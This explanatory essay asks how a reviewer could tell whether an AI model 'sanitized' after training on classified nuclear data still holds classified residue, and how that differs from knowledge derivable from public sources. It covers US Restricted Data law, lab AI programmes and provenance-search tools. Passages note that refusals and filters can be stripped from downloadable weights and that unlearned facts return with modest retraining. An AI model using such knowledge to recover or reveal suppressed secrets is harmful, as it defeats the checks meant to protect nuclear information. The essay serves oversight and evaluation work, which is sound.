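# Telling leftover classified knowledge from publicly derivable knowledge in AI models trained on nuclear weapons data

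## Classified nuclear data and the models trained on it

A few US government laboratories hold the country's detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons in classified files, and they now want AI models trained on those files. Such a model would be useful to many people who lack the clearance to read the files. A laboratory may therefore one day alter a model so that it should no longer hold or reveal the classified material, then ask to share it more widely. The altered version is called a sanitized model, and a reviewer has to decide whether the alteration worked before the laboratory can share it.

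Suppose the reviewer asks why Alloy K, an invented weapon material, turns brittle after twenty years in storage. The model correctly attributes this to a trace impurity shed by the casting moulds, which slowly gathers where the metal's crystals meet. A classified laboratory report from 1974 gives the same explanation. But a doctoral thesis on the open shelves of a university library describes a related alloy that fails in a similar way, and a good metallurgist could work out the rest from it in an afternoon. The thesis is very likely in a strong AI model's training data. However long they study the reply, the reviewer can't tell whether the model recalled the report or reasoned from the thesis, because the wording would be the same either way.

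The reviewer is looking for residue, meaning whatever a sanitized model can still do or output because of its classified training. If the model would have given the same answer without having been trained on the 1974 report, that answer is not residue, even if it is uncomfortable. It may still pose a legal problem because of an unusual feature of American secrecy law.

### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear secrets. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It has no exception for information that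 a private person worked out or that has already been published.

Most classified information in the United States becomes classified only when an official, acting under a presidential executive order, decides that it needs protection and marks the document accordingly. By contrast, Congress itself classified Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act. Under the regulation, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it, using criteria that weigh the harm of publication against its benefits. Other secrets can be declassified automatically on a set date, but the regulation forbids this for anything containing Restricted Data. A leak does not declassify the information either, although the department must consider declassifying it if the leak is sufficiently credible.

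The regulation also distinguishes "information", meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the medium that carries it. It defines "classified matter" as anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information. An AI model is stored in an electronic file, so the legal question is whether that file contains or reveals the explanation for Alloy K, which is the same problem the reviewer has.

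Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Zhang and Henderson describe it in *AI “Born Secret”?*, certain nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". The paper's example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who set out in 1976 to design a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to the paper, the government then classified his work. Passing on such information is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, as the government did with the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

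In practice the doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests. A student's design may meet the definition of Restricted Data as soon as it is written down, but under the same regulation only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details.

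Whether an answer is Restricted Data depends on what it contains, while whether it is residue depends on where the model got it. A model that never had access to classified files could assemble a born secret from library books, and Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would find such an output unlawful. Their prediction relies on a single case from 1979, which they concede is not binding. Finding Restricted Data in an answer therefore does not prove a leak from the classified training, and the answer may still be Restricted Data even if a reviewer rules out such a leak.

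In May, the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule under which the regulation would expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends it. The department committed to withdrawing the rule if it received significant objections by 29 June. If the regulation expired, its procedures would end, but the category would remain because it comes from the Act.

### What training leaves in the weights

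A language model is a fixed series of arithmetic steps that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Training sets the weights. The training program splits text into word fragments called tokens, and at each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.1 if it was 90%. The program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. It makes the adjustments and repeats the process on the next stretch of text, eventually covering more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

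Write *w* for the whole list of weights, *g* for the list of slopes that one batch of text produces, and *η* for the size of the step. In the simplest version of training, each batch changes *w* to *w* − *ηg*. After *N* batches the result is

*w*(final) = *w*(start) − *η* (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ), where the last term is the one for batch *N*.

Real training programs rescale the steps as they go, but the finished file still keeps only their total. Nobody can look at that total and see which part came from the thesis and which from the 1974 report.

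A model doesn't store a fact in one place, because each training step changes almost every weight slightly, and each weight helps produce answers on many unrelated subjects. Researchers can sometimes show that certain layers matter more than others for recalling a given fact, and they have had some success at changing individual facts. But no part of the model holds only what it learned about Alloy K, so nobody can remove that knowledge by deleting one part.

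A model that has already learned the brittle-alloy explanation from public text will give high probabilities to the sentences of the classified report, so the penalties are small and training on the report changes the weights only slightly. Where public text did not prepare the model to predict the report, the penalties are large and the weights change much more. In principle, then, the leftover classified knowledge should be concentrated where the classified record differs from the open literature, meaning everything publicly available, right or wrong. In practice, the boundary between public and classified knowledge is blurred. For example, the thesis may have led the model to favor the right impurity slightly among four candidates, and the report may then have made it the clear choice. The impurity's name was in a sense already public, but the model's confidence in it came from the classified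 report.

Sanitizing a model trained on classified files can mean stopping it from revealing the material or removing the material from it, and the first is much easier. A developer can train the model to refuse certain questions, or put a filter between the model and its users. The knowledge stays in the weights, however, and anyone who gets hold of them can leave off the filter and train away the refusals. To remove the material, developers use unlearning, which is further training that makes the unwanted text less probable, mixed with ordinary text to preserve the model's other skills. Unlearning tends to hide facts better than it removes them. In published experiments, researchers have brought supposedly forgotten facts back with a modest amount of fresh training. If the developer pushes unlearning too hard, the model also loses its knowledge of public metallurgy. The only sure method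 is to discard the weights and train again without the classified files, which means giving up whatever anyone hoped to gain from them.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights could themselves be born secret if they contain nuclear information in a form the public can retrieve, and that perhaps only the weights attributable to that information would be. Nobody knows how to isolate those weights, since the model also uses them for many other tasks. Zhang and Henderson add that where a developer can prevent a model from communicating the secrets, only its outputs might be born secret. On that view, refusals and filters have some legal value for a model that stays on its owner's computers, but hardly any for one whose weights people can download.

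### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

A model can be given a classified document as input or be trained on it. In the first case, a user pastes the document into a question or a search tool fetches it, and the model draws on the text while composing its answer. This does not change the weights, so the model file is the same afterward. Training does change the weights, and only training leaves the kind of residue that sanitizing is supposed to remove. Official announcements about AI and nuclear secrets often do not make clear which of the two they mean.

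In the best-known case, a commercial model seems to read classified data rather than train on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the arm of the Energy Department that oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for work such as the study of plutonium ageing. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. According to a press account quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. The NNSA announcement doesn't mention training the model on laboratory data.

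The pattern was much the same a year later. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, describes how a licensed commercial model helped design a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. The laboratories loaded the model onto classified computers with no outside connection, so that only the government sees what it produces. The protection comes from this isolation, which a sanitized model would have to do without.

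Sandia National Laboratories leads a project to train a set of large models for nuclear weapons work across the three laboratories. According to its *ASC Federated Models*, the models are meant to shorten modernization cycles that now take more than a decade. The laboratories cannot easily pool their files, so they use federated learning, in which each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data. The laboratories then send the copies' weights, not the data, over the network. Software averages the weights into a single model, which each laboratory takes back for another round of training. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reported a working prototype, named Chandler, in December 2025.

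Exchanging weights protects the files themselves, but the averaged weights retain some of what was learned from each laboratory's data, as intended. A reviewer of such a model might therefore find leftover classified knowledge whose source is in another laboratory's archive. The project team knows of this difficulty. According to Sandia Lab News, further research is to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it," two goals that are hard to reconcile.

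Public accounts do not establish whether any of the training data was classified. In an August 2026 update, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, Carlson (2026) describes a team that continues the training of openly available models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family in sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights. Much of the testing uses about two billion tokens of scientific papers posted online since January 2024. The Llama models' data stop in December 2023, so the papers should be mostly new to them, and the team can compare a federated model with one trained on all the data in one place. The second dataset is real material from the three laboratories, and Sandia's first set contains about 150 million tokens. Carlson does not give this material's classification. Si Hammond of NNSA told Sandia Lab News that the agency is "going to need" a lasting ability to train models on its classified datasets,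 which implies that the classified work is still to come.

Sandia's dataset is tiny compared with the one Meta used. Meta trained the larger Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and Sandia's share comes to about one part in a hundred thousand. Nearly all of what a model of this kind can do in physics, metals and explosives comes from Meta's training. The laboratory text has more influence than its size suggests, because the model is trained on it last and it covers only a few subjects, but a reviewer should still expect a great deal of competence that doesn't come from it.

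In December 2025, a week after the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI and federal data, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas on classified AI development, with replies due by 23 January 2026. A summary of the request, NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), lists topics including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), training in classified settings, and technology for anonymizing sensitive data. In a separate request, the Department of Energy (2025) asked how to "anonymize and desensitize data" for training, or to use training methods that preserve privacy. Neither request involved training a model, but both covered cleaning data before training, which is a sounder place to start than cleaning the model afterwards.

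In June 2026 NNSA (2026) opened a cloud service, built with Amazon, that is allowed to process Restricted Data up to the Secret level, the middle of the three classification levels. The service will host the agency's first Genesis work. NNSA could train a model on Restricted Data there, but the announcement doesn't mention any model being trained. Scientific American reports that Genesis will also use AI to search the Energy Department's archive, including the results of classified experiments and weapons tests. A model can do this by reading the documents, without being trained on them.

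The clearest statement of an intention to train models on classified data comes from the Pentagon and does not concern nuclear design. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reported discussions about secure sites where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. Until then, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies' models had answered questions in classified settings but had not been trained on the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and would first test the models on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The report's examples are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, most of which are classified by an official's decision. The born secret doctrine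 would therefore mostly not apply, but the technical problem of identifying leftover classified knowledge would be the same.

No agency, laboratory or company appears to have released a sanitized version of a model trained on Restricted Data, or to have publicly proposed one. No one has publicly confirmed that a large language model has been trained on Restricted Data, though a classified programme could have trained one without announcing it. The review is therefore prospective, and the example of a reviewer asking about Alloy K is hypothetical.

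Even so, there is clear pressure towards such a release. Carlson lists sharing the model without sharing the data among the project's motives. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress has put $150 million into what it calls transformational AI models, which the national laboratories are to build with industry. However, the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* allows NNSA to spend its AI money only in support of its nuclear security missions, which would seem to make a release to the general public hard to fund. A more likely first case is a model for people who work on those missions without full access to the classified information, such as staff at a parts supplier or university researchers on contract.

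## Deciding what counts as leftover classified knowledge

Suppose a reviewer asks a sanitized model 200 questions whose answers appear in the classified files, and it gets 120 right. A model trained only on public text gets 112 of the same questions right. Both models know many classified facts, but the sanitized model's classified training accounts for only about eight of its correct answers, and some of those may be luck. These numbers are invented, but a real test could easily produce similar ones, and the reviewer would need to decide beforehand whether to count all 120 correct answers or only the extra eight as leftover classified knowledge.

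The two findings call for different remedies. Retraining the model without the laboratory's files will remove a secret it learned from those files, but not one it learned from a leaked document on the web, because the new model will learn from the same document. If a reviewer reports only that the model knows classified information, the laboratory can't tell whether retraining would help.

Showing that an answer contains classified information doesn't show that the model learned it from classified documents, or vice versa. A born secret in an answer may have come from library books, and a model can repeat a sentence from a secret report without revealing anything secret, because classified reports can contain plenty of unclassified text.

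Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials who receive a request for a classified document read it line by line and withhold the classified parts. A model's weights can't be reviewed line by line, so the reviewer has to judge the model by its behavior, which mixes what it learned from public and classified sources. The reviewer therefore needs a separate finding for each kind of knowledge, and needs to define both before testing starts, because once the results are in, a laboratory keen to share its model will be tempted to attribute all 120 answers to public knowledge, and a nervous security office to treat them all as leaks.

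### Four kinds of residue

The clearest kind is reproduced content, a passage or value that the model repeats from a classified record. Suppose the 1974 report says Alloy K turns brittle at an impurity level of 437 parts per million, no public source gives a figure, and the sanitized model outputs 437. The strength of this evidence depends on how far public knowledge narrows the answer. If ordinary metallurgy leaves every whole number from 1 to 1,000 open, a guess would be right once in a thousand tries. If it narrows the range to 430 to 445, a guess would be right once in 16, and a competent model might calculate the exact value.

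Training on classified data can also give a model a better sense of which public claims are true. Take Sealant Q, an invented adhesive that cracks in cold weather. Four published papers blame four different causes: moisture, shrinkage, dust and a faulty hardener. Classified tests showed that the hardener was to blame. A model trained only on the papers might give each cause a probability of about 25%, while the sanitized model gives the hardener 85%. Every word of its answer is in a public paper, so a search for text copied from classified documents would find nothing. Picking one of four possibilities takes only two bits of information, a quarter of what a computer typically uses to store one letter. Yet someone working on the sealant might value those two bits more than the papers, because they would otherwise have to test all four causes. Under the regulation's "no comment" policy, people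 with access to Restricted Data may not give outsiders this kind of help.

Laboratories also know which approaches fail, and they publish much less about their failures than their successes. Imagine that the archive records nine attempts to protect Alloy K with a coating, including a nickel coating that looked sound for six years and then peeled. When asked 100 times to suggest a coating, a publicly trained model proposes nickel 60 times, because the textbooks recommend it. The sanitized model proposes nickel only four times and gives no good reason for avoiding it. No single answer would look suspicious, so the reviewer can find this residue only by collecting many answers and noticing what is missing. Unlearning aimed at the wording of the old reports might well leave the avoidance in place. The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on the manufacture of weapons, so it can include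 failed methods as well as successful ones.

The remaining kind is general skill. Suppose the files include thousands of worked calculations of heat moving through layers of metal. Training on them makes the model better at heat-flow problems in general, including those about ovens and house walls. Its answers to those problems contain nothing secret, but they would be worse without the classified training.

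### Whether improved skill should count

Skill literally counts as residue because it remains as a result of classified training. There are also better reasons to count it. A model that has practised on weapons calculations will probably be better at them, which would help someone trying to design a weapon even if every step came from textbook physics. The pattern of improvement can also reveal what the laboratory worked on. If a model is ordinary at most heat-flow problems but superb at those involving one odd shape, an outsider may guess that the laboratory spent years on that shape. Finally, if a reviewer exempts skill altogether, the laboratory can attribute any result it can't otherwise explain to skill.

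One argument against counting skill gained from classified training as leftover classified knowledge is that governments don't treat people that way. A physicist who retires after thirty years at a weapons laboratory keeps a great deal of skill acquired on secret problems, and can teach or work in industry while keeping the secrets themselves. Counting such skill would also be impractical. In Sandia Lab News (2025), NNSA's Si Hammond said the reason for training models on classified datasets was to make AI tools more accurate and more applicable to the agency's mission. If greater accuracy counts as leftover knowledge, every successfully trained model will fail the review, and the laboratory might as well share the model it started with.

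The comparison with the retired physicist is imperfect, because people can copy a model and ask it ten thousand questions overnight. Even so, general skill should probably not count as a failure by itself. The reviewer should measure it, report it separately and check how widely the improvement spreads. If the model has improved about as much on problems about ovens and house walls as on those about weapon materials, it has probably just learned more about heat flow. If nearly all the improvement is in one narrow class of problem, the model may have learned a method that exists only in the classified files. The reviewer should treat a secret method as classified content, even if it looks like skill.

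The remaining worry, that a model could help a weapon designer, is serious, but a developer could give a model much the same ability by training it on more public physics. A review that looks only for leftover classified knowledge would miss this danger in every model that wasn't trained on classified data, so the danger needs a separate test.

### The federal criteria

The reviewer can identify residue but must follow federal rules when deciding whether it is classified. *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the continuously updated online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires officials who classify documents containing Restricted Data to use approved guides or source documents with marked passages. When they can't find guidance that covers an item, they can refer the question up to the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification.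 According to the introduction to the Code's 2018 revision, agencies must protect the document as at least Secret while they wait for an answer. A single model answer that no guidance covers could therefore delay the model's release.

eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* contains the director's instructions. (RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are categories split off from it.) To classify new information as Restricted Data, the director must find that it fits the definition and that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment.

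Section 1045.70 then lists seven things to weigh. Four of them concern harm: whether publication would help others counter or endanger US weapons, significantly help adversaries with military uses of nuclear energy, help terrorists (which the department added in 2018), or damage foreign relations. Two others concern benefits to public welfare, including public debate and economic growth, and to government programs, through lower costs or greater public acceptance. The director cannot classify information if significant doubt remains about the need to classify it.

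The other consideration is first on the list and matters most for AI models. The director must ask whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the classification system. Information is widely known if many people already have it, which someone can check by looking at published sources. It is readily apparent if an expert would see it without being told, which depends on how skilled the expert is and how much work it takes.

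The explanation for Alloy K is not widely known, because nobody has published it. It is much less clear whether the explanation is readily apparent, because the regulation does not define a knowledgeable observer or limit the effort involved. A good metallurgist could work it out from the thesis in an afternoon, and a capable public model might need less than a minute. If the director accepted such a model as a knowledgeable observer, a lot of information could start to seem readily apparent even if nobody published anything new. The regulation does not mention AI, and the director could reasonably object that an answer is not apparent until someone thinks to ask the question.

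Even a finding that everybody knows the information does not decide whether it is classified. That finding is one of seven considerations, and it is meant to prevent a loss of credibility, which the director could decide to accept. The regulation sets a firmer limit in one situation, when the new information falls in a subject area that the government has already declassified. The director cannot classify such information if it is already widely disseminated in the open literature.

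Before applying the criteria, the director considers the presumptions in section 1045.80, which are starting points and allow exceptions. Basic science (including mathematics, physics, engineering and materials science) is presumed unclassified, as are generic weapons effects, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear materials, and most information about civilian power reactors. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives (even for weapons no longer in service), the vulnerabilities of US weapons, and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear materials are presumed to be Restricted Data.

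Classified and unclassified information often cover the same subject, such as the production of nuclear materials, and differ only in level of detail. A reviewer therefore learns little from finding that a model can discuss a sensitive subject, and more from checking whether it gets more specific than its public sources do. The presumptions also support treating general skill leniently, since most of it would fall under basic science.

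All these provisions remain in force. A May 2026 rule would have set an expiry date for the regulation, but the Department of Energy withdrew it on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, because of public objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The department had not planned to change the criteria. The online Code of Federal Regulations displayed a notice of recent changes that July, probably because of the rule and its withdrawal, but the regulation had no expiry section on 13 July.

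eCFR's *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, as displayed on 14 August, lists the section's last amendment as November 2023, when the Department of Energy (2023) only corrected an official's title. An expiry date could still come, because the Department of Energy published an identical proposal alongside the May rule, and that proposal was still pending in July.

### Public and unclassified are separate properties

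Under Section 1045.60, a leak does not by itself declassify Restricted Data. When a credible leak prompts a review, a senior official applies the same criteria that govern classification and may decide against declassifying. The department kept this rule unchanged when it revised the regulation in 2018. The next section warns that the open literature may therefore contain information that is still classified. A reviewer who finds a model's answer on a public website knows where the model might have got it but still doesn't know whether it is classified.

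Information can also be unpublished without being classified. A weapons laboratory's files hold a lot of unclassified material that nobody had a reason to publish. Leaving aside facts that become classified only in combination, information falls into four categories, depending on whether it is classified and whether it is published, shown here with invented examples.

| | Unclassified | Classified |
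|---|---|---|
| **Public** | The density of Alloy K, printed in a handbook | A page of the 1974 report that someone leaked onto a website |
| **Not public** | The report's note on how technicians numbered their samples | The impurity level at which Alloy K turns brittle |

If the model gives the density, the reviewer has nothing to investigate. If it gives a precise impurity level that public knowledge would not lead to, the reviewer has found residue that is also classified. The other two cases are easier to misread.

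A model that repeats the leaked page is giving out classified information, but any model trained on that website might do the same, so the repetition alone is not evidence of residue. The same would be true if an outsider worked out a secret and published it, and the department's leaders then classified it. The sample numbers, by contrast, would be of no use to a weapon designer, but a model that can recite them almost certainly learned them from the laboratory's files. Its ability to recite them shows that something survived the sanitizing, and the reviewer can discuss the numbers without exposing a secret.

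The claim that the hardener causes the cracking in Sealant Q is public, but the fact that classified tests confirmed it is not. The reviewer should list that fact separately instead of marking the whole case as public, because the sanitized model may have kept it.

A fact's place in the table can also change. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years and may declassify items, and a journal can publish a new fact at any time. Suppose the public part of a model's training data ends in December, a journal prints the figure of 437 the following June, and the reviewer tests the model in September. The figure is public by then, but the model could not have learned it from the journal. The reviewer therefore needs to know what was public when the training data ended to decide whether an answer is residue, and its status on the day of the review to decide whether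 it is classified.

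## Establishing what public sources already support

Suppose Sealant Q, the invented adhesive, starts to crack at −31 °C, and a laboratory established the figure in classified tests. A trade journal printed the same figure in 1971, in a table that survives online only as a photograph of the page. Leading AI models trained on public text fail to give the figure when the reviewer asks for it, with answers ranging from −15 to −50 °C. A polymer chemist who has never seen the journal works from textbooks for a week and concludes that the temperature lies between −34 and −28 °C.

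The figure is in print, typical models have not learned it, and a capable person can derive it to within three degrees. If the sanitized model answers −31 °C, the reviewer could defend three different conclusions. A reviewer who checks only whether the figure is in print would find nothing to investigate. One who compares the answer with other models' guesses would strongly suspect that it came from the classified files. One who starts from the chemist's range would be mildly suspicious, because a model that had done the same calculation would still have needed to pick the right one of seven whole numbers.

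The most useful standard for finding residue is what similar models have learned, because the reviewer wants to know what this model would have known without the classified files. The other two standards are more useful to classification officials because they help determine whether information is "widely known" or "readily apparent" under the Energy Department's criteria. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover models with nuclear information embedded in their weights as well as AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools.

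The publication of a figure also doesn't show that the open literature as a whole supports it. If one journal correctly gives −31 °C but five handbooks give −20 °C, a model that gives −31 °C may be relying partly on what it learned from the classified tests.

### What people have worked out from public sources

The best-known attempt to measure what people can derive is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore began in the spring of 1964. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a credible nuclear weapon without secrets, so it gave the task to physicists who had just finished their doctorates. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started work half time, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. They had researched subjects such as liquid helium and the magnetism of atomic nuclei, and had no training in several branches of physics the job required.

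*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), which the government has released with most of its pages blanked out, describes the experiment's rules. The physicists could read any unclassified literature they could find. They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments, but the staff could use only openly available information and techniques, and volunteered nothing. The physicists had to communicate with the oversight committee in writing, because a facial expression could have told them they were on the right track. They needed security clearances to work on their own ideas, since the Atomic Energy Act covered whatever they came up with, and their briefing was legally Secret.

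Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other paperwork. In April 1967 the laboratory told them to assume that someone had tested their device, and gave them the results. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who presented the project to officials, told the physicists it had succeeded. Dobson remembered Frank saying the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records.

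The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) concludes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that there is no public evidence that the design would have worked. He cites the few sentences the government has released from Livermore's critique of the design. In them, Livermore reports that its more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and calls confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. The government later released the 1969 report, in which Livermore states that the experiment succeeded, but the pages that might show why are still blank.

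Both sides could be right, because the physicists might have produced a workable design without good reason to trust it. Wellerstein points out that American and Soviet designers gained their confidence from thousands of test explosions. The physicists had no such data, and only the laboratory could check their answer. A model could likewise reach an answer from public sources and get only its certainty from the classified record, as with the cause of Sealant Q's cracking.

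The experiment also shows that whether something is derivable depends on who is trying and what they already know. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and Livermore had picked them for their ability to do independent research. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. The experiment was not a pure test of public sources either, since the National Security Archive notes that one appendix covered what they already knew about weapons and the "possible security leaks" they found, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. A reviewer who calls something derivable should therefore say who could derive it, with what help and in how long.

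John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, worked faster and with far less support. He wrote his 1976 bomb design for a course whose teachers included the physicist Freeman Dyson. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips found public specifications for nearly everything important, guessed at one component and got an A. People on campus argued for months about whether the design would work. Dyson thought it was too sketchy for the question to be meaningful, but he was alarmed at how easily a twenty-year-old had gathered the material. Wellerstein reports that critics objected to both Phillips's design and Livermore's because the designers had no way of being confident in them.

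Accounts also differ on what happened to the paper. Time magazine, like Zhang and Henderson, says the government classified it. Others say that Dyson took it out of circulation and that no government agency ever seized it. Both could be true, but the popular story of officials confiscating a term paper is probably exaggerated.

Phillips's case is good evidence that an undergraduate could collect the information for a bomb design, but much weaker evidence that public sources were enough to get the design right. He also got some of his information by telephoning companies, and a search of published text would not find it. The Livermore physicists' case is a more useful precedent because people who knew the correct answer checked their work, although most of that assessment is still secret.

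### Searching the text that models learn from

A reviewer can now search for a phrase in trillions of words almost instantly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this by sorting every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na*, *nana*. The two entries that begin with *ana* are next to each other, so a program can count them by finding where that block starts and ends. It finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 43 steps for five trillion entries.

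Infini-gram covers about five trillion tokens from four open collections of text, and in a test on one of them it counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. It can also search for documents that contain several phrases, which helps when a fact has several parts. The reviewer could search for every document that contains any of Sealant Q's trade names, the word "crack" or "fracture", and the number 31.

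OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built on the same index, starts from a model's answer instead of a query, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess which phrase to look for. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear in the training text and keeps those made up of the rarest words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks the documents by relevance. For one model, it searches 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and is not evidence that the answer is true.

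OLMoTrace needs the model's full training data, which most companies keep private. Meta has published the weights of its Llama 3 models but not the text it trained them on, so someone reviewing a laboratory model built on Llama 3 would have to search the open collections instead. Finding the fact there shows that it has been published, but not that Llama 3 was trained on it.

Failing to find a fact in public sources shows much less than finding it. A search for the cracking temperature could miss it because a source writes it as "minus thirty-one", 242 kelvin or −24 °F, gives it in Finnish, or shows it only in a graph or in the photographed table from 1971. Even if no document states the temperature, a reader might be able to derive it from a patent that gives the sealant's recipe and a handbook that gives the cracking temperature for every recipe of that type.

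Even small changes of wording can defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code snippets with renamed variables, a change that need not affect what the code does. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than another tracing method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments found in many files.

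Newer tools can search by meaning as well as by exact wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searched 1.4 trillion tokens for similar phrases and nearly always finished in under 0.3 seconds. Such a tool should catch many paraphrases, but it would not read the photographed table or combine information from the patent and the handbook. For those tasks, the reviewer needs an expert or an AI agent that can read and calculate.

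The reviewer can at least measure how often the search finds facts that are in print. Suppose an expert lists 50 such facts, and a colleague who doesn't know where they appeared finds 35 of them, or 70%. If the reviewer initially gave the Sealant Q figure an even chance of being in print, an unsuccessful search of the same quality should lower that estimate to about 23%, which is still too high to rule it out.

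The search must also take place somewhere secure, because typing a classified figure into Infini-gram's public website would send the secret to an outside computer. A laboratory could instead keep the index inside its own classified network. At seven bytes per token, an index of all five trillion tokens would take up about 35 terabytes of disk. The laboratory would have to protect the results too, because a list of the right public sources can give away a good deal. According to the National Security Archive, when the Energy Department released the reports on the Nth Country Experiment, its reviewers withheld every entry in the bibliography of public sources.

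### What is known about public models

Governments and companies have tested what AI models know about nuclear weapons but have published almost none of the results. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous information out of the model, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the story that November, reports that the work took place in a top secret environment and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings. NNSA now leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's overview *AI*.

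Anthropic acknowledges that these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. A company without access to classified information can write test questions only from the open literature. Its graders can check whether a model knows a published answer, but they can't tell whether an unpublished answer is a real secret or a mistake. NNSA's experts often can tell, but they can't publish their findings.

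Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the Department of Energy announced a classifier in August 2025 that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which used the list to build the classifier. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It did raise false alarms on real conversations, for instance when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons.

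These figures don't help a reviewer much, because the classifier detects a conversation's topic and doesn't check whether the model's answers are correct. A model with no weapons knowledge could still trigger it. The way NNSA shared its knowledge is more useful as a precedent, because an outside company's product benefited from classified expertise without NNSA disclosing the secrets.

Anthropic publishes much more about other weapons than about nuclear ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report of more than 200 pages on the models' abilities and risks, has a long section on chemical and biological weapons, but its table of contents lists none on nuclear weapons. The lack of a section doesn't mean that the models know little about nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will release material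 on AI and nuclear threats only after careful expert review, because publishing it could be hazardous.

The chemical and biological results also show that expert opinion is an unreliable measure of what a model knows. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero, which on Anthropic's scale means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Reviewers also found that some of the figures the model confidently gave for yields and doses were guesses. A reviewer who gets a precise nuclear figure from a public model should therefore ask again several times, in different words, before concluding that the model has learned it.

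Nobody has published a score for how much a public model knows about nuclear weapons, so the reviewer will have to measure it, preferably with a comparison model trained for the purpose.

### Filtering, refusals and the date of a verdict

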